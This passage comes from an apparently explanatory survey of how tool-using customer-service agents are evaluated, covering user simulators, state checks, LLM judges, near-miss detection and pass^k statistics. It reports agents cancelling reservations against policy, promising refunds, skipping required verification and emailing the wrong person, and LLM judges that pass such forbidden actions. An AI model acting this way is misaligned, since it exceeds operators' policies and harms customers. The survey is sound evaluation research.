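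The transcripts suggest that this is because real customers write tersely, so the agent has to ask for more of the details. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. In a task about returning an air purifier, a participant identified himself with just "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

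Zhou and colleagues also estimated how much calibration error comes from ordinary variation by comparing one batch of participants with the others. The error was 8.1 points, compared with 9.6 when GPT-4o played the customer. The best simulators therefore come fairly close to another group of people in outcomes, even though they behave quite differently. But the study excluded participants whose role-playing failed a quality check, which probably made the human customers more obedient.

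Prompting a simulator to act more like a person doesn't reliably make it more realistic. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. It became less polite and held back more information, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people do. Its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points on the 50 tasks they tried.

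The choice of simulator affects results more on some benchmarks than on others. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports standard deviations of only 2.2 and 1.4 on its two success measures when different models play the user. *DV-World* (2026) found that agents' performance on data-visualisation tasks depended heavily on how capable the simulator was. Benchmark builders therefore have to test how much the simulator affects their own results, and Seshadri and colleagues recommend reporting results with several simulators.

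### Customers with changing plans

Newer designs make the simulated user more demanding. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests conversational assistants on 490 scenarios in areas such as travel, health and household planning. Each scenario has a persona, hidden facts and a sequence of aims that the user reveals in stages. In one, a beginner wants an Excel sheet to track stock, then adds barcode scanning, live updates across several shops and demand forecasting, and finally asks for a schedule to build everything within a couple of months. To pass, the assistant has to notice that this has become a major software project and reject the timetable.

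The simulator divides its work so that it can react to the assistant and still follow the scenario. One model reads the assistant's reply and records what the assistant has asked, settled or got wrong. Fixed rules then choose what the user should do next, such as correcting a mistake or adding a constraint, and a model writes the user's message. Replacing the simulator's underlying model changed assistants' pass rates by at most 4 points on a sample of 100 scenarios, perhaps because the rules leave the model fewer decisions.

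Nine models scored between 42.86% (Qwen3.6-27B) and 59.59% (Kimi-K3). They passed at least 87% of the scenarios that only required keeping track of several constraints. They averaged about 25% on scenarios where the request grew beyond its limits or a later request skipped an unresolved decision. The scenarios are a stress test, so these rates don't measure how often assistants fail in everyday use. Chen and colleagues had people audit 100 scenarios, and 87 met all three of their validity criteria.

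### Customers who interrupt

τ-Voice turns the simulated customer into a caller. GPT-4.1 writes the words, a speech synthesiser reads them in one of seven voices, and software adds street noise, coughs and the distortion of a phone line. The simulation advances in steps of 200 milliseconds, during which both sides can speak. Every two seconds while the agent is talking, a language model decides whether the caller should interrupt, and another decides whether to murmur "mm-hmm". The voice services accept audio faster or slower than real time, so the simulator can take as long as it needs to think.

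On the 278 tasks, GPT-5 scored 85% in text. Ray and colleagues found that three voice agents scored 31–51% with clear American speech and no interruptions, and 26–38% under realistic conditions. To separate the causes, they added one complication at a time to the retail tasks. Accents lowered scores by 10 points on average, interruptions and other turn-taking by 7, and noise by 4. The effect of accents varied widely, lowering the score of xAI's agent by 18 points and Google's by 1. Voice agents have improved quickly, and Ray and colleagues report in a later post that the best score had reached 67% by April 2026.

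Two reviewers also looked for the first critical error in each of 91 failed calls, chosen from tasks that most agents could do under easier conditions. They attributed 14 of these errors to the simulator. The simulated caller reads a transcript of the agent's speech, so it never mishears, as a person on a bad line might. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that it is also more patient than real callers and has a perfect memory. The accents are synthetic, so the results for them are only indicative.

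### What simulated users leave out

Simulated customers know what they want from the start. Even Ivan is unsure only about facts he can ask about, and TurnFlow's users change direction according to a prewritten plan. A real customer who wants "a better phone plan" may not know whether price or coverage matters more until the agent explains the options. Barres and colleagues concede that τ²-bench doesn't explicitly model the gap between an expert and a novice, although it does include personas such as a retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) adds users who wander off topic, lose patience, send incomplete messages or request unavailable services. These behaviors lower agents' performance, but the users still have assigned tasks.

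Real customers can also decide that they no longer want something. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 sales conversations between an AI agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, of whom 793 paid. Chen gave a simulator the beginning of a real conversation, asked it for the customer's next message, and had another model rate the simulated and real messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). On average, the simulated messages scored only 0.09 points higher than the real ones for customers who eventually bought, but 0.40 points higher for those who didn't. In the second group, the simulated messages also expressed resistance about half as often as the real ones.

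Part of that contrast would appear even with a perfect simulator. A customer who is about to leave knows it, while the simulator has only the conversation so far. It therefore tends to overestimate the interest of customers who leave and underestimate the interest of those who buy. But Chen's simulator slightly overestimated interest in both groups, which suggests a real bias. An agent that pressures customers would look better in such a test than it should.

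Most simulated customers do not judge the work they receive. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in real sessions where people and agents built apps, games and designs together, users inspected the product before accepting it or asking for changes. The researchers then introduced ten faults into simulators, such as an instruction to approve broken work. Four existing methods for evaluating simulators each detected at most six of the ten faults, and some of their combined scores favoured the simulators that accepted broken work. A simulated customer that sounds natural may therefore be a poor judge of whether the agent has finished.

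### Why benchmarks keep them

Saving money and time is the most obvious reason to simulate the user. Using GPT-4.1 as the customer in τ²-bench cost about 6 cents per conversation, so simulating the customer for four runs of all 114 telecom tasks would cost about $27. Seshadri and colleagues expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four retail tasks. At that pace, people would need about 70 hours to complete the same 456 conversations, and a developer might want to repeat the test after every change to the agent.

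Simulators also make comparisons between agents fairer. Every agent can get a simulated customer with the same instructions, and τ-Voice can reproduce the same noise at the same moments. In telecom tasks, the benchmark's builder can check the customer's statements against the state of the simulated phone, which is impossible when a real person describes their phone from home.

A fixed script would be cheaper still, but it can't respond to what the agent does. Chen and colleagues tested this in TurnFlow by replaying a user's recorded messages from a conversation with one model to another model. They chose pairs of models that had got opposite results on the same scenario. In about half of these cases, the replay changed the second model's result to match the first's. When they replayed the messages from a model's own earlier conversation to it, the result changed only 3.6% of the time. The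 recorded messages evidently reflected the behavior of the model the user had been responding to.

It matters a great deal for a leaderboard if a simulator raises some agents' scores more than others', whereas adding 10 points to every agent's score may not matter much. The two τ-bench studies can't show whether simulators favour some agents, because each had people talk to only one agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues propose using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

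## Deciding whether an episode succeeded

Graders can disagree about whether an episode passed or failed. In one episode from τ²-bench's airline domain, a customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation, which the airline's policy doesn't allow. The agent should refuse, but it cancels the reservation with the cancellation tool, and the conversation ends politely. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) grades this episode in several ways. The state check failed it because the database no longer matched the gold state. A language model that read the conversation passed it. A simple rule compared whether the task called for a change with whether the agent made one. It labelled the episode a "premature commitment", Im's term for a write that the policy forbade.

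### Checking the database and the messages

The original τ-bench uses two checks, which Yao and colleagues combine in one formula:

r = r_action × r_output

Each factor is either 0 or 1. The first, r_action, is 1 if the final database is identical to the gold state. The second, r_output, is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of information that the task's answer lists. Multiplying them means an episode passes only if both are 1. For the cancelled reservation, r_action is 0, so the episode fails regardless of what the agent wrote to the customer.

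The state check misses anything that doesn't change the database. Suppose an agent correctly leaves a reservation alone but tells the customer that it has cancelled the flight. The database is correct, so the episode passes the check, but the customer now expects a refund that won't arrive.

The second check is a substring match, a search for an exact run of characters. In Mei Davis's task, it checks whether 54.04 and 41.64 appear in the agent's messages, but not what the numbers refer to. If an agent swapped them and told Mei that the exchange would save her more, it would still get r_output = 1. If it rounded the amounts to $54 and $42, it would get 0, although Mei could have made the same choice from the rounded figures.

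Yao and colleagues acknowledge that r = 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since it doesn't show whether the customer confirmed the action. The rounding example suggests it isn't always necessary either.

A state check can also miss an attempted policy violation if the tools enforce the policy. When the tools block a forbidden cancellation, an agent that tries it leaves the same database as one that refuses immediately, so both get the same grade. If the tools don't enforce the policy, the cancellation goes through without an error message, as *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out, and the check catches the mistake because the final state is wrong.

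### Checking conditions, events and code

Assertion functions, such as the telecom domain's test that the phone is connected, check only the conditions written into them. If the agent fixed the connection by having the customer turn on expensive roaming, a function that checked only the connection would pass the episode. In the airline example, an author would need to write an assertion that the reservation is still active.

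A grader can also look for events during the episode, as ToolSandbox does with its milestones (required events) and minefields (forbidden ones). A milestone can distinguish an agent that looked up a contact's number from one that guessed it correctly, which can't be done by checking the sent message. In the airline task, a completed cancellation would be a natural minefield. But the task writer has to foresee what agents might do. A milestone can fail an agent that took another sensible route, such as using a number the user had already supplied, and minefields catch only the harms the task writer listed.

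For coding tasks such as SWE-bench's, the grader runs a test suite on the agent's fix. Each test runs part of the program and compares the result with the expected one, so fixes written in different ways can pass. A suite can miss bugs in behaviour it doesn't test. For example, a repair to a calendar program could pass every test and still fail on 29 February if no test includes a leap year. A suite can also reject a good fix, for example if a test requires exact wording for an error message that the task didn't specify.

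### Using a language model as the judge

An LLM judge reads a transcript and grades it. It doesn't need a gold state, so a company can use it on real conversations, where nobody has written down the correct outcome. It can also assess things that are hard to check with code, such as whether an explanation was clear.

Some benchmarks give the judge more than a transcript. *ClawBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday web tasks, gives its judge the task, the agent's trajectory and a recording of a person doing the same task. Where possible, it also supplies the data the agent tried to submit at the end. The judge should pass an agent that reached a result equivalent to the person's by a different path. This is practical for websites whose databases the benchmark's builders can't inspect.

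Language models can also replace a real database by tracking what it would contain. Chuang and colleagues test shopping and payment agents this way in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*. One model simulates the tools, and another, the state tracker, maintains a "proxy state", a structured record of the database's supposed contents. If the agent asks to add $200 to a customer's balance, for example, the tracker should update the balance only if the simulated tool reports success. After every tool call, the tracker rereads the whole episode so far, because errors could accumulate if it only updated its previous record. At the end, an LLM judge compares the proxy state and the agent's messages with the scenario's specified outcome. The judge decides whether the agent succeeded and, if not, whether the agent or the simulated user was at fault.

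This method inherits the errors of every model involved. Human reviewers found the tracker's record correct in 92% of 50 sampled updates. For the final verdict, Chuang and colleagues report over 90% agreement between people and the judge, but their more detailed results show that two experts and the judge all agreed on only 82.7% of conversations. Both can be true, because the lower figure also counts cases where the two experts disagreed with each other. (The sample is supposed to be 50 conversations, but no whole number out of 50 gives 82.7%, so one of the figures is probably wrong.)

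The scores also depended on which model was the judge. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced a GPT-5 model, five agents' success rates fell by 5 to 12 percentage points, but their order stayed the same. A proxy state may therefore be good enough for comparing agents during development, but a statement such as "this agent completes 86% of tasks" means little without the judge's name.

### Comparing four graders on 2,160 episodes

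Im tested whether graders can stand in for one another. Two agents, based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, attempted 50 airline and 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench. Each agent tried each task three times under each of four sets of safeguards, which gives 90 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 2,160 episodes. Four graders scored all of them:

- The state check used the benchmark's full answer, including the gold state.
- The LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the conversation and tool calls but had neither the answer nor the airline's or shop's policy.
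- The policy-aware judge was the same model with the policy added.
- The boundary evaluator, a rule that involves no language model, compared whether the task's answer includes a write with whether the agent made one. It passed the episode if the two matched.

Im asked the LLM judge for two verdicts on each episode, and the two agreed with each other 98.2% of the time. But the judge's final verdict matched the state check's on only 56.2% of episodes. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the state check failed, and failed only 17 that the state check passed.

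These counts imply that the judge passed about 96% of episodes. A judge that passed every episode would always agree with itself, and it would agree with the state check on 53.4% of episodes, only slightly less often than the actual judge did. High self-agreement is therefore no evidence that a judge can tell successful episodes from failed ones.

To find out which graders were right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 episodes without seeing any grader's verdict. They judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to make or withhold a write, then met to settle their disagreements. The table shows how often each grader matched the final labels, with the sample weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes. The last row is a rule that always answers "yes".

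| Grader | Request handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision about writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| State check | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Boundary evaluator | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| LLM judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| Policy-aware judge | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Always "yes" | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

The LLM judge was barely better than a rule that passes every episode at deciding whether the agent handled the request correctly. It wrongly passed an estimated 39.9% of all episodes and wrongly failed 1.8%. The state check did much better, wrongly passing 7.0% and wrongly failing 11.2%.

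No grader beat the "always yes" rule on policy compliance. The human labels are also least reliable for this criterion. The two annotators initially agreed on 65% of episodes, and on 74% after they met to clarify the criterion and relabelled them. Because two people with the same policy document disagreed this often, a grader's low agreement with their final labels is hard to interpret.

The annotators confirmed 11 forbidden writes, including cancellations like the one in the airline example. The LLM judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. The judge's input had shortened versions of long tool results and was missing the middle of long conversations, so Im repeated the test with complete transcripts. The judge then passed 10 without the policy and all 11 with it.

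The boundary evaluator caught all 11 episodes, but this follows almost automatically from how Im selected them. In each one, the agent made a write that the task didn't call for and the annotators agreed that this was wrong, so an evaluator that flags every unexpected write had to catch it. The wider test is more informative. The evaluator caught 24 of the 53 episodes in which the annotators disagreed with the agent's decision about writing. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task did call for a write, but the agent wrote the wrong thing or wrote it at the wrong time. A grader that checks only whether a write happened can't detect such errors, such as moving a passenger to the wrong flight.

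### What a stricter judge costs

Im also tried stronger judges on complete transcripts of the 120 labelled episodes. Fifty-five of the episodes were fully correct, meaning the annotators answered yes to all three questions.

| Grader | Forbidden writes passed, of 11 | Fully correct episodes failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
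| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Boundary evaluator | 0 | 2 |
| State check | 0 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model, matched the human labels on whether the agent had handled a request correctly 73.7% of the time, compared with 60.4% for GPT-4.1 mini. When given the policy document, it caught every forbidden write but also marked 40 of the 55 fully correct episodes as failures. A company that used this judge to trigger human review would have to review most of its good conversations.

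Some of those 40 verdicts may be more reasonable than they look. The annotators had agreed to judge policy compliance by how the episode ended and to forgive missteps that the agent corrected. A judge with the full policy may count such missteps, or a skipped confirmation, as violations. Im doesn't break down the 40 verdicts, so it is unclear from the table how many were false alarms and how many were real lapses that the annotators' criterion excused.

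The study included only 11 forbidden writes, the cases that matter most. Both annotators worked for the same company, and one was Im. All the LLM judges came from OpenAI. Im also chose the 120 episodes partly based on where the graders disagreed, so the raw counts in the table don't estimate how often each error would occur in practice. But the pattern is clear enough to show that an arbitrary LLM judge shouldn't be treated as a substitute for a state check.

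A model's verdict can also be wrong because the model doesn't see all the evidence, as happened with the experiment's safeguards. In three of the four conditions, GPT-4.1 mini checked each proposed write before the agent made it. Without safeguards, agents made forbidden writes in 11.1% of episodes (19.3% in the airline domain and 0.8% in retail), and the checks didn't significantly reduce this rate. In one retail episode, the checker rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, repeatedly objecting that nothing confirmed the order was still pending. The tool result did confirm it, but at character 950, and the checker received only the first 800 characters of each message.

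### Correct endings that depended on luck

A state check can also pass an agent that never verified whether its action was allowed. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who says she booked a flight that morning and wants to cancel it. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and the agent cancels without looking up the booking date. The final state is correct if she is telling the truth, but the same behaviour would break the policy if she had booked the flight last month.

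Rabinovich and colleagues call such an episode a near-miss and detect it from the trajectory. They use ToolGuard, an earlier system that converts a written policy into short programs called guards that each check whether a particular write is allowed. They run the corresponding guard for every write in an episode. When the guard depends on a fact, such as the booking date, their program searches the agent's earlier tool calls for any lookup that returned it. If there is none, the agent acted without the necessary information.

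Rabinovich and colleagues tested six models on the 50 tasks of a corrected version of the airline domain, with four attempts per task. Of the trajectories that contained a state-changing call, 8% to 17% had a near-miss, meaning that the agent skipped a check but still reached the gold state. Im cites this range as a share of calls, not trajectories. Because these episodes reached the gold state, the near-misses aren't the forbidden writes that Im studied.

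The figures probably understate how common the problem is among passing episodes. Qwen2.5-72b made writes in 144 of its 200 episodes but passed only about 78, so many of those 144 must have failed. Its 12 or so near-misses are 8% of the 144 but at least 15% of the episodes it passed.

Most often, agents failed to check a flight's status before moving a customer onto it. Some of these omissions might be harmless, and a human clerk who trusts a regular customer might skip the same step. How serious they are depends on whether customers have a reason to lie. In another of the paper's examples, a patient booking a clinic appointment says he is a Gold member, and nearly every agent gives him the discount without checking.

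*PolicyGuide* (2026) uses a related measure but counts individual calls. In passing episodes, an ordinary agent skipped at least one required lookup before 25.4% of its successful writes in the airline domain and 47.6% in retail. These percentages aren't comparable with Rabinovich and colleagues' because the two studies use different denominators and guards.

Programs that check trajectories also need to be checked. When GPT-5.1-Codex wrote the search code for Rabinovich and colleagues, at least 59% of the code's alarms were false, because it missed lookups that the agent had made. Code from Claude Sonnet 4 matched one author's labels perfectly on about 400 episodes. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) describes a subtler error in labels for published τ-bench runs. The labelling program used ID numbers to match tool calls to their results, but most of the trajectories reuse these numbers, so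 the program paired some completed actions with unrelated results.

Writing a guard for every rule takes work, and language models can help with that too. *Willful Disobedience*, by Sharma, Barke and Zorn, presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks its trajectories against them.

### Combining the trajectory, service logs and final state

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu et al., 2026) grades agents from several records of the same episode. Its 300 tasks include office work with simulated email and calendars, work with videos and documents, and professional consultations. The harness saves the trajectory where the agent can't alter it, and each simulated service logs the requests it receives. After the agent finishes, the harness takes a snapshot of the files and other results. It loads the grading scripts only after that, so the agent can't read them during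 the task.

The three records answer different questions. If an agent reports that it has emailed a client, the trajectory shows the attempt, the mail service's log shows what the service received, and the snapshot shows whether the agent also saved the report that the client needs. The grader turns this evidence into a score from 0 to 1:

score = s_safety × (0.8 × s_completion + 0.2 × s_robustness)

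Completion is a weighted score over about seven criteria per task. Programs check the objective criteria, such as whether a file contains the right fields, and LLM judges assess the others. Robustness measures how well the agent recovers from errors that the harness injects. If email and calendar calls both fail at first and the agent later gets only the calendar to work, its robustness is 0.5. If a program finds a forbidden action in the tool calls or logs, safety and the whole score are both 0. Otherwise, safety is 1.

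In one task, the agent has to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, but the contact list contains three people named Zhang. The agent should ask which one. Nine of the 14 models that Ye and colleagues tested scored zero on all three attempts because they wrote to one of the Zhangs without asking.

Ye and colleagues defend this severity by arguing that an agent that takes a forbidden, irreversible action is not even partly fit for use. But an agent that did nearly everything right before emailing the wrong Zhang gets the same score as one that did nothing. The researchers therefore also record the type of violation, so others can apply milder penalties later.

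The formula is more lenient about unfinished work. In the main experiments the harness introduced no errors, which makes robustness 1 by definition, so every attempt without a safety violation starts with 0.2 points. The pass mark is 0.75, so the agent needs a completion score of only (0.75 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8, or about 69%. In τ-bench, an agent that made two of three required changes would fail.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether one LLM judge could replace this system. They gave Gemini 3 Flash each conversation with every tool call, and the grading programs' code. Across more than 2,000 trajectories, it missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the full system had found and 15 of 118 failures to recover from errors. Two human reviewers, who didn't know which grader had given which verdict, agreed with the full system on all 12 missed safety violations and 13 of the 15 missed recovery failures.

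The paper calls this kind of judging "trajectory-opaque", which is misleading because the judge had the trajectory. Adding the service logs didn't help, as the judge missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms. It had the rule and the evidence but didn't reliably apply the rule, whereas a program can compare an email's recipient with a list. The comparison favours the full system in one respect, because it counts only the 27 violations that the system detected and would leave out any harm that no rule anticipated.

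LLM judges did much better on the open-ended criteria, giving exactly the same score as human reviewers on 95% of 300 randomly chosen items. This doesn't necessarily contradict Im's results, because the judges had quite different tasks. Ye and colleagues ask about one criterion at a time and supply a reference answer, while Im's judge had no reference answer and had to decide whether a whole episode had succeeded. A random sample also includes many easy items, which raise the agreement rate.

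### Choosing a grader for a task

The choice of check depends on what separates success from failure in the task and which record would show it. If a request has one correct outcome, such as returning a particular bottle for a refund to a particular credit card, few methods work better than a state check. If the customer also needs a fact, the task author can add a substring match, preferably for a short, distinctive string that the agent is unlikely to rephrase.

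Tasks with several good outcomes, such as booking any cheap hotel near the station, need assertion functions. These should check that the hotel is cheap and near the station, that the agent made only one booking, and that it did not change the customer's other reservations.

When the correct response is to refuse, the benchmark's author should make sure that the grader can fail an agent that acts. A state check does this if a gold state exists. For a live service without one, Im suggests specifying in advance whether each type of request should lead to a write, then running the boundary evaluator on the logs. This takes little effort, but for many types of request, whether a write is correct depends on the case. A cancellation request should lead to a write if the customer booked an hour ago, but not if she booked a cheap fare last month, so the service's operator would have to distinguish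 these cases before grading the agent.

Checking whether an agent followed rules about procedure requires the trajectory. If an agent must verify a caller's identity before discussing an account, the final database won't show whether it did so in time. A program can check the order of the calls, and it should accept every reasonable way of getting the same information, as Rabinovich and colleagues do. If an action affects someone outside the conversation, such as the recipient of an email, the service's log is better evidence than the agent's report.

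An LLM judge is most useful for what remains, such as whether the agent explained a refusal clearly. The builder should give the judge narrow questions and a reference answer where one exists, and check that truncation hasn't removed relevant facts from its input. If the whole environment is simulated, a proxy state makes the judge's task more definite, but the builder still has to validate both the judge and the tracker that infers the state.

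Many tasks need more than one of these methods, so benchmark designers must decide whether to combine the scores or report them separately. Multiplying the scores makes sense when one failure makes the other successes worthless, as when an agent pays the right amount to the wrong person. Separate scores are more helpful to a developer who wants to know what to fix. *ClawTrack* (2026), for instance, reports one score for the outcome and another for the quality of the agent's individual turns.

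Before relying on an LLM judge, the builder should have people label a sample of episodes that includes enough of the failures that matter. Overall agreement can be misleading when most episodes are good. If 95 of 100 episodes are correct and the other five contain forbidden refunds, a judge that passes everything agrees with the labels 95% of the time and catches none of the refunds. The builder therefore needs to count wrongly passed and wrongly failed episodes separately, and decide how many good episodes to accept sending to human review to catch one forbidden refund.

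## Turning repeated runs into a score

A grader judges one episode, but the same agent may behave differently the next time. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, repeatedly runs the τ²-bench airline tasks. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a cheap fare that the airline's policy doesn't let her cancel. *τ²-Bench: Airline* (OpenRouter, 2026) shows GPT-4o-mini citing the rule and refusing in one run, but cancelling the reservation and promising a $208 refund in another. A useful score therefore has to reflect how often an agent succeeds.

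### Three ways to count successes

Suppose an agent has a fixed chance p of passing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Then:

- pass^1, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is p.
- pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts succeed, is pᵏ.
- pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A benchmark reports the average of these values over its tasks. The pass@k metric comes from code generation, where tests can identify a working attempt. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench because a better second attempt doesn't help a customer whose flight the agent has already wrongly cancelled.

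Nobody knows p, so the tester runs the task n times and counts c successes. The estimates are

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The first formula takes every possible group of k attempts and finds the share in which all k succeeded. Each group has a chance of pᵏ of being all successes, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals pᵏ on average. The other formula finds the share of groups in which every attempt failed, and subtracts it from 1.

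For an agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 trials, the estimates are:

| k | pass^k | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| 2 | 15/28 = 0.54 | 27/28 = 0.96 |
| 4 | 15/70 = 0.21 | 1 |

The last entry is 1 because only two trials failed, so any group of four includes a success.

Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power, instead of using the formula, overestimates pass^4 on average. Here, 0.75 to the fourth power is 0.32, while the formula gives 0.21. Suppose an agent passes a task half the time, so that its true pass^2 is 0.25, and the task is run twice. The formula gives 1 if both runs succeed, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.25. Squaring the observed success rate also gives 1 if both runs succeed, but it gives 0.25 if exactly one does, which happens half the time, so it averages 0.375.

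The formulas need at least k trials of every task. In 2024, one retail episode with GPT-4o as the agent and GPT-4 as the customer cost about $0.61, so estimating pass^8 for all 115 tasks would have cost at least $560.

### Two agents with the same average

Two agents could each pass 75% of attempts on a 100-task test in different ways. Agent A always passes the same 75 tasks and fails the other 25, while Agent B has a 75% chance of passing each task.

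| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass^1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| pass^4 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| pass@4 | 0.75 | over 0.99 |

A company using agent A could send the 25 troublesome kinds of request to its human staff, if it can recognise them. Agent B's failures can't be predicted, but a second attempt will usually fix them if something detects the failure and the first attempt did no damage.

The table also shows why *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) computes these metrics for each task before averaging. Raising agent A's overall average to the fourth power would give 0.32, less than half its true pass^4.

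Pass^4 is the chance of handling the same request correctly all four times, which is easy to confuse with the chance of serving four customers in a row correctly. If four customers each bring a randomly chosen task, both agents have the same 32% chance of serving all of them correctly.

Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. These were some of the first τ-bench results, from 2024, with at least three trials per task:

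| Model | Retail pass^1 | Airline pass^1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.7% | 32.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.2% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.8% | 14.4% |

GPT-4o's pass^8 in retail was below 25%. It would have been about 2% if the model had been equally likely to fail every task, and 61% if it had always failed the same ones. GPT-4o could evidently do some tasks reliably, but much of its average came from tasks it passed only sometimes.

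### How big a difference has to be

Claude 3 Opus trailed GPT-4o by 17 points in retail and by half a point in the airline domain. To judge whether such gaps mean anything, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. If an agent attempts n tasks once each and passes a share s of them, the standard error is

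SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

and the 95% confidence interval is s ± 1.96 × SE. An agent that passes 80% of 50 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/50) = 0.057, so its interval is about ±11 points. One that passes 98% of 114 tasks, the size of the telecom test, has an interval of about ±3 points.

That last interval includes scores above 100%, which are impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) explain in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this formula tends to give intervals that are too narrow for small benchmarks, and that its interval for a perfect score has zero width. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval, which stays between 0 and 100%. The Wilson interval is 93.8% to 99.5% for an agent that passes 112 of 114 tasks, and 67% to 89% for one that passes 40 of 50.

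The difference between two agents' scores is less certain than either score, because both scores contain error. For two agents near 80% on 50 tasks, the interval around the difference is about ±16 points. For two agents near 98% on 114 tasks, it is about ±4 points.

Both agents usually attempt the same tasks, though, and Miller shows that comparing them task by task reduces the error if they tend to pass and fail the same ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the ±16 falls to ±11. This comparison requires each agent's result on every task, which a leaderboard of averages doesn't provide. It can also reveal that a small lead depends on only a few tasks. One agent could lead another by 6 points on a 50-task test by passing three tasks that the other failed, with identical results on the other 47. If the agents were equally good, the same agent would still come out ahead on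 all three of those tasks a quarter of the time.

A single run of 50 tasks can support a claim that an agent scoring 80% is better than one scoring 55%, but not that it is better than one scoring 75%. Likewise, scores of 96%, 97% and 98% on a telecom leaderboard are too close to rank the models.

### What more runs can fix

Running every task several times helps, but only up to a point. Miller divides the error into a part that comes from the choice of tasks and a part that comes from chance within each run. With K runs per task,

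SE² = (V_tasks + V_runs/K)/n

where V_tasks measures how much success rates differ between tasks, and V_runs measures how much results vary when the agent repeats a task. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes V_tasks 1/12 and V_runs 1/6. On a 50-task benchmark, this gives an interval of ±14 points with one run per task and ±10 with four. Even unlimited runs would leave it at ±8, so a builder who wants more precision than that has to write more tasks.

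A common mistake is to treat four runs of 50 tasks as 200 separate tasks. In the same example, that would give an interval of ±7 points, which is too narrow even for unlimited runs of those 50 tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the paper on Microsoft's ThinkingBox, avoids this by resampling whole tasks and keeping each task's 20 outcomes together.

If a developer only wants to know whether a change to an agent improves its score on one particular test, the choice of tasks doesn't matter and extra runs are much more useful. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of each of 12 configurations of model, harness and temperature on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The paper calculates that, with a typical amount of noise, detecting a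 5-point improvement takes two runs per agent, a 2-point improvement takes nine, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. A test with 50 tasks would have about three times as much noise between runs.

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the noise, because the software and hardware that run a model introduce tiny numerical differences. One pair of runs at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. The model then wrote that it would "search for" a piece of code in one run and "check" the source code in the other. This led to a narrow search in the first run and a wider one in the second, and only the wider search ended in a successful fix.

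### Several requests in one conversation

A customer with three questions may need all three answered correctly, so a success rate for single requests can make an agent look more useful than it is. Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) measured this in November in *ToolTurns*, using 2,620 problems. Each problem has an initial request and two follow-ups that a simulated user writes in response to the conversation. In one, the user asks when the "big game" is, and the agent has to find out that she means a Los Angeles Lakers basketball game in October.

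The best of nine agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 69.6% of individual requests but resolved all three requests in 39.8% of dialogues. If its successes had been independent, it would have completed 0.696³, or about 34%, of the dialogues. Its successes therefore tended to occur in the same dialogues. Some dialogues may be easier throughout, or an agent that finds the right tool early may keep benefiting from it.

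All nine agents did worse on both follow-ups than on the initial request. Opus 4.8, for example, resolved 74.7% of initial requests, 65.4% of first follow-ups and 68.6% of second follow-ups. Some of this decline may come from grading errors, so it doesn't prove that longer conversations are harder for the agents. The LLM judge saw only the tool results for the request it was grading, so if an agent correctly reused something it had looked up earlier, the judge could wrongly mark it as made up. Gholami and colleagues haven't measured how much of the decline this explains.

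### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

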